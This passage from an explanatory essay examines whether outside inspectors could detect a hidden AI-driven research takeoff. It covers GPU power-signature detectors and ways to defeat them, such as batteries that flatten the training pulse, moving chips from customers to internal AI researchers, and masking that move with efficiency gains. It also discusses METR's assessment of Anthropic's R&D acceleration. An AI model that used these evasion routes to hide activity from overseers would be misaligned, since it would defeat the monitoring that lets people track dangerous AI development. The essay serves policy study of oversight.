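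*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) followed up on the same type of chip with a different approach. Its detector learned what the operator's declared work looked like, rather than what training looked like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It can fail without warning if the original recording of permitted work is wrong.

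Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, which is small by current standards. An inspector would need physical access to the servers and would probably have to stay at the site. The researchers also tried to conceal training, but their attempts usually failed or required substantial extra resources. These methods are designed to detect training, so they would not distinguish a chip serving customers from one running the company's own AI researchers.

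### When operators smooth the load

Companies have a legitimate reason to smooth out the power demand of AI training. When thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, the swings in demand can cause trouble for the grid. Analysts at S&P Global call this demand "volatile, spiky" and list smoothing it among the five main uses of batteries at data centers. Some newer chips, including Nvidia's GB200 generation, can also limit the swings.

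Kimpson and colleagues expect that a battery large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no pulse for an outside meter to record, though they did not model one. Such a battery would cost money and waste some energy, but it would not slow training. A flat load is therefore weak evidence either way, because it could come from inference or from training behind a battery that the operator installed to help the grid.

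An inspector could put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is fairly easy if the battery serves a whole building or a row of servers. If the battery is inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too, and the inspector needs much the same access as for putting a probe on the chips.

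## A takeoff inside clusters that already exist

Even an inspector who monitored every chip could miss a software-driven intelligence explosion, because AI systems run inference both when they do research and when they answer customers.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a company might keep such a system to itself. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so the company that automates their work first can pull further ahead. It may then prefer not to sell its best systems, and some might only ever be used inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues warn that an internal intelligence explosion could lead to "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation". They also think that outsiders can't confidently work out from public evidence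 what these systems do or how risky they are.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that substantial automation of AI research "could occur without external visibility". Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Girish Sastry, who was first author of the 2024 paper that made the case for monitoring compute.

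Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce one company could run on its present chips. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day:

AI workforce = 10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

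That is 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts working days rather than discoveries, and many of the 20 million would have the same ideas.

### Moving chips from customers to research

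Suppose a company uses half the power at a 1 GW campus to serve customers, close to OpenAI's overall split in 2025. It then moves most of the chips serving customers to its own AI researchers.

| Use of the chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| Training and experiments | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| Internal AI researchers | 50 MW | 450 MW |
| Total | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |

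The company now has nine times as many AI researchers. If roughly half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW produces its 10¹³ tokens a day, 450 MW would support around 10 million AI researchers, with the same wide uncertainty.

From outside, almost nothing has changed. The buildings, fans and substation are the same, and an equally busy chip draws about the same power whoever sent the request. Average demand could rise somewhat, because AI systems doing research inside the company might use the chips while customers sleep. But a utility would see the same rise if the company found customers in another time zone. Less data would leave the campus, though only someone with access to the network could measure that. If the company used the chips for training instead, they might add to the pulse in the power draw, but the pulse would already be there because the campus was already training models.

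Real companies have plenty of chips they could move to other work. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. It also finds that final training runs use only a small fraction of research compute. Most of it goes to experiments and other work that outsiders never see as a finished model.

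However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to reassign the chips that run their models for customers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The workforce can also grow without using more power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Newer chips in the same halls would also help, because they do more computing per megawatt. As long as the campus stays at 1 GW, it needs roughly the same cooling, however much computing its chips do.

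### The compute bottleneck

The main reply is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the illustration, the workforce grew ninefold but the compute for experiments didn't grow at all. How much faster research would go depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If they are complements, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Economists often describe this with a formula such as:

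Research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both relative to their starting level, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. With L = 9 and K = 1, output quadruples if labour and compute are fairly good substitutes (ρ = ½). It triples as ρ approaches zero, where output is the square root of L × K. If labour and compute are complements (ρ = −1), output rises only 1.8-fold, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

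Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a better model on the same chips, and the experiments then have to keep up with that model. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI systems doing the research might get better at it. Nobody has the data to settle the question, partly because it would have to come from inside the companies.

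If experiments have to grow, moving chips away from customers helps only once. Giving experiments all 400 MW used for customers would raise their compute from 450 to 850 MW, a factor of 1.9. Compute would grow by the same factor in under six months if it grew as fast as the spending Josh You describes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (an Epoch AI analysis). A takeoff would therefore soon need chips from somewhere else.

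Even then, a takeoff might not need new buildings. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company with enough money could rent much of the rest. SpaceX already rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. New sites would be easier to see, but the leading companies are already building them, so a new site is poor evidence that a takeoff has begun.

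The calculation that Chan and colleagues make about timing is also hard to reconcile with waiting for construction. It depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough AI research to make the next improvement arrive sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Historical data on three areas of AI give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take about 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take:

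4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the current pace would take about five weeks. On the same assumptions, most of the acceleration comes late: the pace takes nine or ten months to double, then rises another fivefold in the next seven or eight months.

A gigawatt site takes about 1 to 3.6 years to build. If construction began at the start of the takeoff, the pace would have nearly tripled by the time a one-year build finished, and passed tenfold before a build of a year and a half or more did. If the calculation is right, the takeoff would have to run mostly on chips already installed or sites already under construction.

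There are good reasons to doubt the calculation. It assumes that AI has already automated all AI research, and it leaves out limits on compute and data. Two of the three estimates of r have 90% intervals that extend below 1. They also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more, so the company would need to keep improving models it had already trained. It is unclear how far that can go.

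### A measured acceleration at Anthropic

A smaller acceleration has already happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, got its evidence from inside the company.

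METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising, so a large speed-up is likely but its size is very uncertain. The index is also becoming less useful as models approach the top scores on its benchmarks.

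*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Even a perfect estimate of Anthropic's training compute would therefore probably have missed it. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

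Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If experiments and labour are equally important, as in the middle case of the formula above, labour has to be four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. The two numbers are close, but Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

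The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to settle the dispute about compute. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

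This was not a takeoff in the full sense. Chan and colleagues think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though it is probably getting close. It wasn't a secret either, since Anthropic invited METR in. But we can still use it to ask which outward signs had changed.

### Signs outside the company

The evidence from released models was ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were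 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Release dates can mislead outsiders too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR could date a model from the day most employees got access to it. The public sees only the launch, if there is one, and by then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. Better tests of public models would not remove this delay, and testing is becoming harder, as METR's post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title.

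Informed outsiders had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The best public clues came from Anthropic, which had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in one of its model reports six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote.

Even Anthropic's public statements understated what it knew. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the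 company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

A secret takeoff might also show up in a company's finances. A company that took chips away from customers would earn less from them while its computing bill stayed the same, so its spending might outpace its sales. Anthropic's accounts don't clearly show this. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, while the net loss grew from $12.1 billion to $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the growing loss largely to computing costs, but Epoch AI puts the quarter's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, less than half the loss and well below revenue. Revenue also grew much faster than compute spending, even though progress sped up that year.

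Customers might notice if a company rationed its service or raised prices to free up chips, but an ordinary chip shortage can have the same effects. A company could also hide the change by making its models cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In the illustration, customers lost four fifths of their chips, so a fivefold improvement in efficiency would give them the same service as before.

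Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, so hiring is easy to track, but it is harder to interpret. A company whose AI systems do the research might stop hiring researchers, but it might also hire more people to supervise the systems or sell the results. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up there.

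Financial obligations and staff would still limit secrecy. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years and says it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations, so it can't neglect its customers for long. Such a company also has thousands of employees, some of whom would probably talk. But a takeoff that lasted a year or so might end before the money ran out, and insiders' warnings don't always persuade people. Mowshowitz says that insiders had been warning loudly about fast progress for some time, yet METR's report surprised many readers. A state project could avoid the commercial signs entirely, because it would have no customers, prices or public accounts.

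Figures on how a company divides its chips would be more useful than any of these signs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included compute allocation among three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow, and Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators to monitor them. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between safety and making models more capable. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, including how much companies spend on human researchers, experiments and running AI systems that do research. In the illustration, that last figure rose ninefold while the campus's power draw stayed at 1 GW.
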